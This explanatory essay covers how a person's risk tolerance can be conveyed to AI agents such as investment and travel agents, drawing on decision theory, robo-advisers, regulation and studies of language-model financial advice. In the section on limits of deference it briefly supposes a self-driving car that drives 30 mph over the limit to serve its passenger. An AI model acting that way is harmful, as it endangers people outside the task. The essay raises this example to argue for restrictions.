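# How to convey a principal's risk tolerance to an AI agent

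## What it means to pass on a risk tolerance

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions for someone instead of only answering questions. It may invest savings, buy supplies, book travel or run software. Most of these actions have uncertain results, so the agent has to decide how much risk to take with the money or time of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Brokers, lawyers and personal assistants have long had the same problem with their clients, and finance in particular has developed rules and measurements for it.

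Suppose a principal gives an agent $100,000 and the instruction "invest this carefully". One agent might put all of it into short-term government bonds, while another might put half into the same bonds and half into a fund that holds shares in thousands of companies. Both would be following the instruction, because "carefully" could mean that the balance should never fall or that neither one company's failure nor a decade of inflation should do much damage. Two hypothetical scenarios show how much the results could differ. If shares drop 30% in a year while bonds hold steady, the mixed portfolio loses $15,000 and the bond portfolio loses nothing. If bonds instead return 3% a year and shares 7%, the bond portfolio grows to about $134,000 in ten years and the mixed portfolio, rebalanced every year, to about $163,000. CFA Institute's *Investment Risk Profiling* (2020), a guide for financial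 advisers, lists undefined words such as "conservative" and "aggressive" among the warning signs of a bad client questionnaire, because their connotations depend on context.

### Tolerance, capacity and beliefs

"Carefully" is unclear partly because it doesn't distinguish how a person feels about risk from what that person can afford to lose. Risk tolerance is how much risk the principal is willing to take for a better expected result. Risk capacity is how much loss the principal can afford, given wealth, income, obligations and time.

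Davies (2017), in *New Vistas in Risk Profiling*, uses an imaginary investor, Christy, to distinguish risk tolerance from risk capacity. She has $1 million to invest for ten years, no other assets or debts, and no need to spend any of it. The right level of risk therefore depends only on her tolerance, meaning her willingness to accept possible bad outcomes for the chance of good ones. Davies then supposes that Christy must spend the whole portfolio on a single purchase at the end of the ten years. Her tolerance is unchanged, but the right level of risk now falls as the date approaches, slowly at first and then fast, reaching zero in the last days because one bad week in the market could spoil the purchase. Davies argues that capacity is the tighter constraint for most investors, and that advisers neglect it because it is harder to measure.

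An agent also needs beliefs about how likely the outcomes are, and these can be wrong even if it knows its principal perfectly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats differences in beliefs between an agent and a principal who share the same values as a separate case from differences in values. A principal may want the agent to differ from them only in its beliefs. For example, someone who overestimates the chance of a stock market crash can reasonably hope that the agent has a more accurate estimate.

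### Ana's gamble

Ana has $100,000 and is indifferent between keeping it and taking an even chance of gaining $20,000 or losing about $12,500. That is enough information to calculate her risk tolerance as a number.

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Ana's gamble leaves her with $120,000 or $87,500, so its expected value is 0.5 × 120,000 + 0.5 × 87,500 = $103,750. She would take it if she cared only about expected value, but hardly anybody cares only about that. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but only the second could ruin the person who takes it.

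Economists deal with this by averaging scores instead of dollars. A utility function is a formula that scores outcomes so that the option with the highest average score is the one the person prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. Suppose getting wet scores 0, carrying an umbrella scores 5, and walking dry with free hands scores 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it at home averages 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the scores are 2, 4 and 8 instead, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home wins by 4.4 to 4. To choose under risk, an agent therefore needs to know how far apart its principal's scores for the outcomes are, as well as their order.

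The certainty equivalent turns these scores back into money. It is the sure amount that a person values as much as a gamble. For Ana's gamble, it is the $100,000 she already has, which is $3,750 less than the expected value. That difference is the most expected value she would give up to avoid the uncertainty.

Why would a sensible person pay such a price? The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli gave an answer in 1738, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells: an extra coin is worth less to someone who already has many. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000, and a pauper cannot. A common formula with this property is

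u(W) = W^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where W is wealth and γ (gamma) is relative risk aversion, a number for how strongly a person avoids risks measured as a share of wealth. When γ is 0, the score is simply the amount of money, and the person is indifferent to risk. As γ rises, each further dollar adds less to the score. (At exactly 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the natural logarithm of W takes its place.)

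To find Ana's γ, count wealth in units of $100,000 and try γ = 3, which makes the formula −1/(2W²). Keeping her money scores −0.5. Winning scores −1/(2 × 1.2²), about −0.347, and losing scores −1/(2 × 0.875²), about −0.653. The average of the last two is −0.5, the same as keeping the money. The minus signs do no harm, because only comparisons between scores count. Multiplying through by −2 gives a tidier check: 0.5/1.2² + 0.5/0.875² is about 1. So Ana's γ is about 3. People with other values would see the same gamble differently:

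| γ | Certainty equivalent of Ana's gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $103,750 | take it |
| 1 | $102,470 | take it |
| 3 | about $100,000 | indifferent |
| 5 | $97,780 | keep the $100,000 |

The formula works in proportions, so a millionaire with the same γ would be indifferent to an even chance of gaining $200,000 or losing about $125,000. That is a strong assumption about people, but it lets a single number cover bets of any size. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates of γ from 92 studies and corrects them for publication bias, the tendency of some results to be published more easily than others. The corrected mean is 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. The studies used consumption data rather than questions like Ana's, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that her γ of 3 is ordinary for an investor.

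An agent could know Ana's tolerance and still fail her. Suppose the agent has γ = 3 exactly right but believes that the chance of winning is 60% when it is really 50%. It will then risk a loss of up to about $17,200 for the same $20,000 gain. To an observer, it would seem to be acting for someone much bolder, with a γ a little below 1. Or suppose Ana must pay a $90,000 bill next month. If she loses the gamble, she will have only $87,500 and will be unable to pay. Her feelings about risk may not have changed, and an agent that looked only at γ would still treat the gamble as a fair offer.

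Researchers also disagree about what γ measures. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* that a woman who prefers a small sure sum to a slim chance of a fortune may dislike uncertainty, or may simply have no use for a fortune. The formula combines both in one number. Clatterbuck and colleagues would treat them separately. In their example, Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a dull one, and both put the chance of getting a table there at 50%. Nate tries for the table, and Kate books the dull restaurant. If those valuations are utilities, trying the fashionable restaurant maximizes expected utility for both of them. Rival theories of choice add a separate term for attitude to risk to accommodate Kate's choice. The distinction may not matter much for an agent that only has to reproduce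 Ana's choices between sums of money.

Language models also have different certainty equivalents. Mikaelson and colleagues offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even-odds gamble worth ten tokens on average. In one version, the models chose for a human whose preferences they had to guess. GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent was 9.50 tokens, which counts as risk neutral on the test's scale. Claude Opus 5's was 7.98 and Kimi K3's was 7.76. If a principal doesn't specify a risk tolerance, the agent's level of caution therefore depends on the model.

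### The four formats

To replace that default with her own tolerance, Ana has to put it in some form that the agent can use. There are four main formats:

- A personality label, in which Ana would hand over a short character description such as "you are a cautious investor".
- A mandate, in which she would hand over written instructions in ordinary language on what the money is for, which losses she could live with and what the agent should avoid.
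- Numeric limits, in which she would hand over a list of bounds, for instance at most 40% in shares and no single holding above 5%.
- A utility function, in which she would hand over the formula above with γ set to 3, and the agent would pick whichever option has the highest average score.

### Fidelity, and three ways to lose it

A format should be judged by its fidelity, meaning how closely the agent's risky choices match those the principal would make or endorse on reflection. Reflection matters because people do not stand by everything they do. Davies distinguishes a client's stable, reasoned willingness to take risk from the short-lived attitudes that show up in behaviour, such as the panic that leads a client to sell everything at the bottom of a crash. An agent that learned to copy that panic would match the client's behaviour fairly closely, but it might make choices the client would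 later regret.

The simplest measure of fidelity is the match rate, the share of new choices in which the agent picks what the principal picks. It doesn't measure whether the principal would endorse those choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports match rates from an experiment with 267 American adults. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then chose from 13 new pairs. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict the new choices. It matched 65% of them with no information about the person, 71% with the person's written instructions, and 74% with the 13 earlier choices.

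An agent can fail to match Ana because her risk tolerance was measured inaccurately. If someone asks her about the gamble after a bad week in the markets, she may name $9,900 as the largest loss she would accept, when on most days she would say $12,500. The formula then gives a γ of about 5 instead of 3, which describes a more cautious investor. Any method that starts from people's answers therefore depends heavily on how reliable those answers are.

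The encoding may also be wrong even when the measurement is right. An assistant who knows that Ana's γ is 3 might write it up as a rule that no investment may risk more than 5% of her money. The agent must then refuse an even chance of gaining $20,000 or losing $6,000, which Ana would gladly take. In Ellis and Huang's travel example, a person asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The agent understood every word of the request, but the traveller had not said that they wanted to avoid such a wait.

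Finally, the agent can misread a good instruction. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) gave six small open models a standard 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, first with neutral prompts and then with cautious ones. The same cautious wording had quite different effects on two of the models. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 22.7 points to 15.9, from "average" to "low", but lowered the score of a related model trained for mathematics only from 27.8 to 25.0, which was still "average". Both models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures are unlikely to carry over to current agents.

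These failures look alike from the outside, because the only visible result is a choice that Ana would not have made. They need different repairs (asking her again, rewriting the instruction, changing the model), and they can mask one another, as when an overly cautious instruction goes to an agent that takes too much risk. Ellis and Huang isolated the encoding by having Claude write instructions from each participant's 13 choices and giving those to the agent in place of the participant's own. The match rate rose from 71% to 73%. The agent ran on the same model in both cases, so the difference came from how the instructions were written.

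The larger shortfall is the quarter or so of choices that no method matched. An ordinary economic model with the same utility formula as Ana's, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75%, which is within the margin of error of the agent's result. Careless reading by the agent is therefore unlikely to explain the shortfall. More probably, 13 choices are too few to measure risk tolerance well, or people choose too inconsistently for anyone to predict them much better.

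### A tight connection or a long one

Risk tolerance also matters outside investing, such as when an AI agent books travel. Suppose it can book Ana a one-hour connection or a four-hour one. With the short connection, she has a 10% chance of missing her flight and waiting 15 hours for the next. Her average wait is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.4 hours, against four hours for the long connection, so an agent that goes by averages should book the short one. Many travellers would still prefer the long one. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two people, Pat and Matt, who hate sitting in airports equally and hate missing flights equally, yet Pat arrives three hours before departure and Matt arrives one hour before.

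Capacity matters here as well, because a traveller with a job interview that evening cannot risk the 15-hour wait, however relaxed she is about flying. Beliefs matter too, because the 10% may be wrong for a small airport in January. Ana's γ does not carry over, because it describes risks to her wealth, and a night in an airport is not a loss of wealth. A careful investor may not be a careful traveller either, since risk tolerance, according to the CFA Institute guide, tends to be specific to a domain. Before an agent could use a utility function to choose between these two flights, somebody would have to find out how bad Ana considers a missed connection compared with three more hours in a departure lounge. In a mandate, she could just write that she must never miss the last flight of the day.

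## Deciding how closely the agent should follow its principal

Before Ana expresses her risk tolerance, someone has to decide how closely the agent should follow it. People who act for others don't always adopt their attitudes to risk. A doctor doesn't have to order every test an anxious patient wants, and a financial adviser may decline to help a client put all his savings into cryptocurrency. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways of building an agent. A proxy agent replicates its user's attitude to risk. With off-the-shelf tools, the developer fixes each tool's risk profile, and the user chooses a tool from a menu, as employees choose a fund for their retirement savings.

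### A proxy or a tool

Suppose Ana's agent puts her retirement savings on a very risky bet without asking her, and she ends up slightly richer than a safe investment would have made her. She has lost nothing if she cares about risk only because it affects how much money she ends up with. But if she also minds having her savings gambled with, the agent has done something she objects to, even though the bet paid off. A proxy, which shares her risk tolerance, would not have placed it. The case for a proxy is even stronger when the agent writes emails and arranges meetings in her name, because other people will take its boldness or caution for hers.

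The main argument for a tool is that developers can test it. A developer can simulate a cautious, a moderate and a bold travel agent, then publish how many flights each one missed and how long its users waited in airports. A proxy fitted to one person has no comparable record. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the broker Charles Schwab's model portfolios as an example of such a set of options. An investor can choose between them using Schwab's hypothetical figures for 1970 to 2014, without knowing what γ is. In those figures, $10,000 grew to $389,519 in the conservative portfolio, which held 30% in shares and had a maximum loss of 14%, and to $892,028 in the aggressive one, which held 80% in shares and had a maximum loss of 44.4%.

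A tool may also serve people better than their own caution would. Many people would turn down a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. But a hundred independent tosses on the same terms have an average gain of $12,500 and only about a 7% chance of losing money overall. An agent that makes hundreds of small decisions could cost Ana a lot if it refuses every gamble she would refuse on its own. This is a stronger objection to copying single choices than to using proxies, since a proxy could apply Ana's tolerance to the total.

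Philosophers disagree about whether someone acting for another person must defer to that person's attitude to risk. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, considers a patient who can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18. The gamble loses slightly less on average, 1.8 years, but a cautious patient may sensibly prefer the certain loss. Whether her doctor must choose it for her may depend on why she is cautious. If she dislikes exposure to risk in itself, the usual reasons for respecting a patient's values apply to that dislike too. If she is cautious only as a way of securing years of life, a doctor who uses another reasonable method is still pursuing what she wants, and she might even be glad to have someone bolder acting for her. Thoma doesn't settle the matter and notes that the two kinds of caution would be hard to tell apart in practice.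 For an AI agent, the simplest remedy is to ask the principal whether she wants it to choose as she would or as a good adviser would.

### Five classes instead of a fitted number

Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, lean toward the tool, partly because they doubt that anyone can calibrate a proxy well. Answers to hypothetical lottery questions are noisy, and a model that fits noisy answers closely will reproduce the noise. They have more faith in a blunt question about how willing a person is to take risks in general. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, answers to that question gave a fairly reliable picture of people's overall attitude, in line with what they reported about smoking, traffic offenses and choice of occupation. The proposal is therefore to ask for a number from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (completely willing) and assign the user to one of five classes.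 Their example is an agent that plans trips to the airport:

| Answer | Class | Arrival before an international flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | average aversion (the default) | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | extreme risk love | 1 hour |

The agent could later adjust to the user's behavior, but only within the domain where it observed that behavior, so that a habit of leaving little time to catch flights would not affect how it handles the user's pension. Clatterbuck and colleagues predict that such classes may do better than calibration by learning alone, but they did not test this.

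A rough calculation for Ana suggests why they could be right. Suppose bonds return a safe 3% a year and shares return 7% on average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely returns scatter) of 16%. A common approximation values a portfolio with a share w in stocks at

3% + 4% × w − (γ/2) × 0.16² × w²

where the last term is the penalty for risk. With Ana's γ of 3, the best value of w is about 52%. Moving away from it by a distance d costs (γ/2) × 0.16² × d², so small errors cost very little and large ones add up quickly. If Schwab's three portfolios are the only choices and everything outside shares counts as safe, the moderate one, with 60% in shares, costs Ana the equivalent of $24 a year on her $100,000. The conservative one would cost her $187 and the aggressive one $299.

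Suppose a proxy fits γ to an answer Ana gave after a bad week in the markets, and arrives at 5 instead of 3. It puts 31% of her money in shares, which costs her about $167 a year, or seven times what the moderate portfolio costs her. To beat that portfolio, the proxy would have to estimate γ at between about 2.6 and 3.5, which is hard to do from a few questions.

Coarse classes fit people at the ends of the scale less well. An investor with a γ of 10 should hold about 16% in shares, and the conservative portfolio would cost her around $260 a year. The general question can also put someone in the wrong class for the task at hand, since a mountaineer who answers 9 may be timid with her savings. In the German survey, people's answers about different areas of life, such as driving, health and money, correlated at about 0.5, so an answer about one area accounts for only about a quarter of the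 variation in another.

The airport table has a different weakness, which is that it fixes the number of hours regardless of the trip. Three hours may be far too long at a small airport on a quiet morning and barely enough at a crowded one before a holiday. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention a better way to define a class, by how bad an outcome the agent plans for. The most cautious agent might assume the worst 5% of cases and work out the departure time from the queues at that airport. The agent would still have to learn risk capacity separately.

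Learned calibration also shows some promise. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, using 13 of a person's earlier choices raised the match rate from 65% to 74%. But the 65% baseline came from an agent that knew nothing about the person, and a well-chosen class might have achieved some of the same gain.

### When the agent doesn't know

An agent sometimes has to act before it knows which risks its principal would accept. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, imagines an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat greatly helps a spasm but causes intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice does nothing for a spasm and slightly relieves a pulled muscle. A person could reasonably choose either for their own shoulder, but Buchak argues that they should choose ice for the acquaintance. Her general rule is to use the other person's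 attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise to assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

She doesn't apply the same rule to tastes. Someone buying ice cream for a friend can pick chocolate because most people like it, even if a large minority prefers vanilla. But no one may risk the heat on a stranger's behalf just because most people would risk it for themselves.

Another of Buchak's examples shows what a cautious attitude looks like in numbers. A worker whose present job scores 4 considers joining a start-up, where she has a 20% chance of an outcome that scores 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The average is 4.01, so expected utility slightly favors the start-up. In Buchak's own theory, the guaranteed score of 1 counts in full, and each improvement on it counts according to the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person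 might square those probabilities:

1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 ≈ 3.10

She would stay where she is. A bold person might take square roots instead, which gives 4.88, and leave. Buchak rules out extremes, such as never driving anywhere for fear of an accident, but says nobody may be able to draw a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable caution. A developer who followed her rule would still have to choose a number.

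Buchak defends caution on the grounds that a person who ends up badly off is owed a stronger justification than one who merely ends up less well off than she could have been. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that a missed gain is a loss too, and that ranking it below other losses already assumes a cautious attitude. Their reply is stronger for the investment example than for the shoulder example. In the ten-year scenario above, a saver who held only bonds finished about $29,000 behind one with a mixed portfolio, so a cautious default can do real harm over time. Still, the rule counts against an agent that treats an unknown principal as nearly indifferent to risk, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the test by Mikaelson and colleagues. An agent can also usually ask its principal, so it needs a default only when a reply would come too late or the decision is too small to justify an interruption.

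How people decide for others doesn't provide a standard for the default. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others. But there were differences within particular types of decision. People took less risk for others in medical decisions and more in social ones, such as whether a friend should ask someone out. With money, they took more risk for others when the choice was about gains and less when it was about losses.

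Most of that research used students and other laypeople, and professionals might behave differently. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) found no consistent difference between choices made for oneself and for others in four experiments with 1,337 people. In one of them, 271 Norwegian financial advisers made a pension decision for either themselves or a client. An experiment of that size could miss a small difference, and the choices were hypothetical. Still, neither result suggests that people are generally more cautious when they risk what belongs to someone else.

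### Where deference should stop

Buchak leaves open whether to defer to an unreasonable attitude to risk. Developers have to answer that question because they share responsibility for what they sell. Clatterbuck and colleagues borrow the distinction between recklessness and negligence. A driver who knows that her brakes are bad is reckless, and one who never has them checked is negligent. By the same standard, a developer who releases an agent without testing how it behaves under different risk profiles is negligent. Offering an investment agent that puts everything into lottery tickets might be reckless, even if some customers want it. Human advisers already face similar limits, since suitability law requires investment advice to fit the client's circumstances as well as their risk tolerance.

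Developers need to restrict what an agent may do as well as how much risk a user may say she tolerates, because an agent that follows a cautious user can still put other people at risk. For example, a self-driving car that faithfully copies its passenger's aversion to being late might calculate that driving 30 miles an hour over the speed limit gives her the best chance of arriving on time. This would endanger everyone else on the road. A cap on stated risk tolerance would not prevent it, because the passenger is being cautious about lateness.

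Clatterbuck and colleagues list several arrangements between complete deference and a single fixed risk profile. For example, an agent might follow its user's attitude to risk unless that attitude is unreasonable, or start from a default that the user can only partly adjust. For Ana's own savings, deference with a few exclusions seems best, because she bears most of the losses herself. The case for tighter limits gets stronger as more people besides the user are exposed to the risk.

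A developer can't meet this responsibility just by making the user approve each action, because the user also needs enough time and information to refuse. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in March 2018, it had sounded an alert to the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

### Which version of the principal counts

Even a fully deferential agent needs to know whether to follow what Ana says, what she does or what she would endorse on reflection. These can differ, as when a self-described bold investor sells in a panic and later regrets it. Clatterbuck and colleagues regard preferences that reflect a person's deepest values as the ideal target but also the hardest to elicit, and they set these preferences aside. One of their suggestions could still partly help to elicit them. After a bad result, the agent could tell Ana that the outcome had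 a 20% chance and ask whether she still wants it to make decisions like that one. Her answer would reveal more about her risk tolerance than a complaint about the result, which might only reflect bad luck.

In advance care planning, people record the medical treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people aged 40 or over train an AI agent as their proxy and test it on five decisions about resuscitation. The scenarios ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, with relatives in disagreement. The agent, based on the now outdated GPT-4o, agreed with the participants 86.7% of the time. Human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the participants had only just trained the agent and were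 deciding about imagined illnesses.

Few people have ever had to make such a choice, so past behavior offers little help. Their written wishes may be years old, and many people don't know they can update them. Sim and colleagues therefore favor an agent that learns a person's values over time and speaks up for them in conversations about care, rather than one that takes over the decision. Some of their participants wanted a human to sign off on any decision the agent made.

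A cautious default would be hard to apply to these decisions because it isn't obvious which option is cautious. Resuscitating a patient avoids the risk that she dies when she could have recovered, but it creates the risk that she survives in a condition she would have found unbearable. The agent needs to know which outcome she fears more before it can choose the cautious option.

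## How financial advisers turn a client's answers into a portfolio

Investing is an easier case than resuscitation because people broadly agree on which choice is cautious. Over a few years, a portfolio with more in shares can usually lose more than one with more in bonds. An adviser can therefore rank portfolios by risk before meeting a client, and then only has to find the client's place in the ranking. Robo-advisers, automated services that turn a questionnaire into a portfolio and manage it, do this with little or no human help. They managed more than $600 billion in the United States in 2019, according to *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019).

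### From thirteen answers to a share in stocks

Ana would start with a questionnaire, such as the well-known 13-question scale that John Grable and Ruth Lytton published in 1999. In one question, she imagines she is on a television game show and chooses one of four prizes. The last column of the table below shows the guaranteed amount that would be worth as much to her as each prize, based on her γ of 3 and her $100,000.

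| Prize | Points | Average winnings | Worth to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 in cash | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 50% chance of $5,000 | 2 | $2,500 | $2,410 |
| 25% chance of $10,000 | 3 | $2,500 | $2,240 |
| 5% chance of $100,000 | 4 | $5,000 | $1,930 |

Ana should take the second prize, which earns her 2 points. Someone with the same wealth and a γ of 1 should take the fourth. But the formula can hardly explain why anyone with $100,000 would take the cash, since that would require a γ above 60. People who take it are probably thinking about the prize alone, not their total wealth. The points rank people from cautious to bold but don't measure γ.

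The 13 answers add up to a score between 13 and 47, which falls into one of five classes. A score of 18 or less counts as low risk tolerance, 23 to 28 as average, and 33 or more as high. If Ana scores 26, her risk tolerance is average, and a robo-adviser with Schwab's three portfolios would probably give her the moderate one, with 60% in shares. Some services divide people more finely, such as Wealthfront, one of the first American robo-advisers, which uses a score from 0.5 to 10 in steps of 0.5. Most robo-advisers build the portfolios from cheap index funds, using a formula that weighs average return against variance, much like the one that gave Ana 52% in shares.

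The service also has to consider how much Ana can afford to lose. Suppose it scores tolerance and capacity from 0 to 10, and Ana, who has a $90,000 bill due next month, gets 6 for tolerance and 1 for capacity. Averaging the two gives 3.5, which would still put some of the money for the bill into shares. Taking the lower score gives 1 and keeps nearly all of that money safe. The lower score is the better rule here because being willing to take risks won't help Ana pay the bill if the shares fall.

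After that, the robo-adviser mostly keeps the portfolio close to its original mix. If Ana has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and shares fall by 30%, she has $82,000 left, 51% of it in shares. To get back to 60%, the robo-adviser sells $7,200 of bonds and buys shares. Many services wait until the mix has drifted some way from the target before they trade. The robo-adviser therefore buys shares just after a crash, when Ana may feel least like owning them. It keeps rebalancing this way until she changes her answers, usually at a periodic review.

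### What the rules require

In the United States, the rules depend on who gives the advice. The suitability rule of FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers, is Rule 2111. It requires a broker to have reasonable grounds to believe that a recommendation suits the customer, given factors such as their age, finances, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. Since June 2020, a stricter Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, Regulation Best Interest, has covered brokers' recommendations to ordinary households instead of Rule 2111. Robo-advisers usually come under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which obliges them to act in the client's best interest.

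An online form can't notice a client's puzzled look as a human adviser can, so SEC staff issued guidance in 2017 asking robo-advisers to consider whether their questions are clear and gather enough information, and how they handle conflicting answers. For example, the form could show a warning to a client who says she could never accept a loss and then picks the gamble with a 5% chance of winning $100,000. FINRA's 2016 report on digital advice distinguishes a client's willingness to take risk from her capacity for it.

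MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, requires anyone who advises a client or manages a portfolio to ask about the client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. A firm that can't get this information may not recommend anything, even a cautious default. Guidelines from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, tell firms to look at the answers as a whole and work with the client to resolve contradictions, such as an aggressive attitude to risk combined with little investment experience. A firm that offers periodic assessments must carry them out at least once a year.

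The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in 2023 as part of its Retail Investment Strategy. In June, Mitra (2026) reported in *Member states split over EU retail strategy* that the package had advanced despite disagreement among governments. By early July, the European Parliament's economic committee had approved the negotiated text, but Stepnitzka (2026), an official of the European fund industry's association, argued in *The illusion of the finish line* that the work was far from over. MiFID II is a directive, so member states must write the changes into national law before they take effect, and the existing duties still apply in late 2026.

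None of these rules specifies how many questions to ask or which score should lead to which portfolio. They also don't require a firm to find out how much its advice would change if the client filled in the form again. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Same Person, Different Advice* that suitability assessments should report this.

### How much of the client's tolerance reaches the portfolio

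Robo-advisers turn answers into portfolios in very different ways. Michael Tertilt and Peter Scholz examined 13 of them in 2016, seven from Germany and three each from Britain and the United States, by running large numbers of answer combinations through their questionnaires. The services asked different questions, and the same client could get quite different advice from two of them. Some questions had no effect on the assessment. Ross (2019), in a summary of *To Advise, or Not to Advise*, reports that most of the questionnaires also fell short on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely the answers to different questions agree.

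The low alphas are weaker evidence than they look, partly because alpha tends to rise with the number of questions, so short forms tend to score lower. Alpha will also be low for a form that covers both tolerance and capacity, because someone willing to take risks may have little money to lose. The unused questions are harder to excuse, since a client who answers them will assume they affect her portfolio.

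Human advisers match portfolios to their clients' risk tolerance only loosely. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, studied more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients. On average, the least risk-tolerant clients had 40% of their portfolios in risky assets and the most tolerant had 80%. But risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income and everything else on file about the clients together explained only 12% of the variation in how much risk clients took. The adviser's identity alone explained 22%, and adviser identity and client information together explained 30%.

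Advisers can seem more influential than they are if bold clients seek out bold advisers. To rule this out, Foerster and colleagues looked at clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients typically held and toward what the new adviser's clients held. Advisers also seem to have passed on their own tastes. The earlier working paper, *Retail Financial Advice* (2014), found that among advisers whose own portfolios were on record, the adviser's portfolio was by far the strongest predictor of how much risk his clients took.

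The 12% may understate how much advisers respond to their clients, because the recorded risk tolerance is a noisy measurement and an adviser may know things about a client that never reach the file. But moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the share in risky assets by 20 percentage points, half the gap between the least and most risk-tolerant clients. By the approximation in the previous section, holding 20 points too much or too little in shares would cost Ana the equivalent of about $154 a year. The fees would cost her more. The Canadian clients paid 1.5% a year more than they would have paid for a life-cycle fund, which shifts from shares to bonds as the investor ages, and on $100,000 that difference is $1,500 a year.

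### When the adviser is a language model

For *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (2024), Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues gave professional and lay advisers descriptions of investors and asked how much each investor should hold in risky assets. Both groups responded to the investor's characteristics broadly as economic theory recommends, but their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their advice. In 2026 the same team, publishing as Bakshi and colleagues, added a language model to the comparison and reported that its advice responded to the investor's declared risk tolerance about three times as strongly as the human advice did.

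That could be an improvement, given how little the Canadian advisers' portfolios reflected their clients' tolerance, but it also carries more of the noise in a client's answers into the portfolio. A strong response to tolerance can also leave too little weight for capacity. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, found that stated tolerance largely determined the advice of several GPT models. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a study of leading models in 21 countries, found that the models did not account for the household's balance sheet even when the prompt included it.

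The choice of model also matters, as the choice of adviser did in Canada. In the 21-country study, advice depended on which model the household consulted and hardly at all on where the household lived. King's College London reported in *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) that most of the models studied recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, with little reduction in long-term volatility. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They collected recommendations from 32 models for 64 investor profiles and judged the advice generally suitable. These findings are compatible, since advice can be suitable on average and still depend too much on one answer.

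The regulators' remedy for doubtful answers, going back to the client, seems to work well with language models. Bakshi and colleagues gave seven models the details of 200 real American households, including an earlier answer to a four-level question about risk. When the new answer was one level away from the earlier one, the models changed the recommended share in stocks by an average of 33.5 percentage points. In another version, the adviser first asked about the difference. If the client said the new answer was a mistake, the recommended share ended up only 1.9 points from where it had been. If the client said the change was deliberate, the models changed the share at least as much as they had without asking. Warning the models in the prompt that such answers are unreliable worked less well, because it roughly halved their response to real changes too. The clients' replies were scripted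 and clear, so real conversations would probably go less smoothly.

### How often to ask again

Ana's tolerance may really change over the years, for instance after a divorce or an inheritance, and asking her often gives the adviser fresh information. But Capponi and colleagues show with a mathematical model that asking often can backfire, because each answer also reflects how Ana feels about the market's recent performance.

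The model multiplies Ana's true γ by a mood factor:

reported γ = true γ × exp(−β × s)

Here s is the average monthly surprise since the last meeting, meaning how far the market's return was above or below what investors should have expected, and β measures how strongly she reacts to it. A single bad month changes s less when the average covers a longer period. Suppose β is 4 and Ana's true γ is 3, so that, by the same approximation as before, it would suit her to have 52% of her money in shares. The market has just fallen 15 percentage points short of expectations in one month, with no surprises before that. If the adviser asks her every month, s is −0.15, she reports a γ of about 5.5, and it puts 29% of her money in shares. If it asks every three months, s is −0.05, she reports about 3.7, and it puts 43% in shares. With yearly meetings, she reports about 3.2, and it puts 50% in shares.

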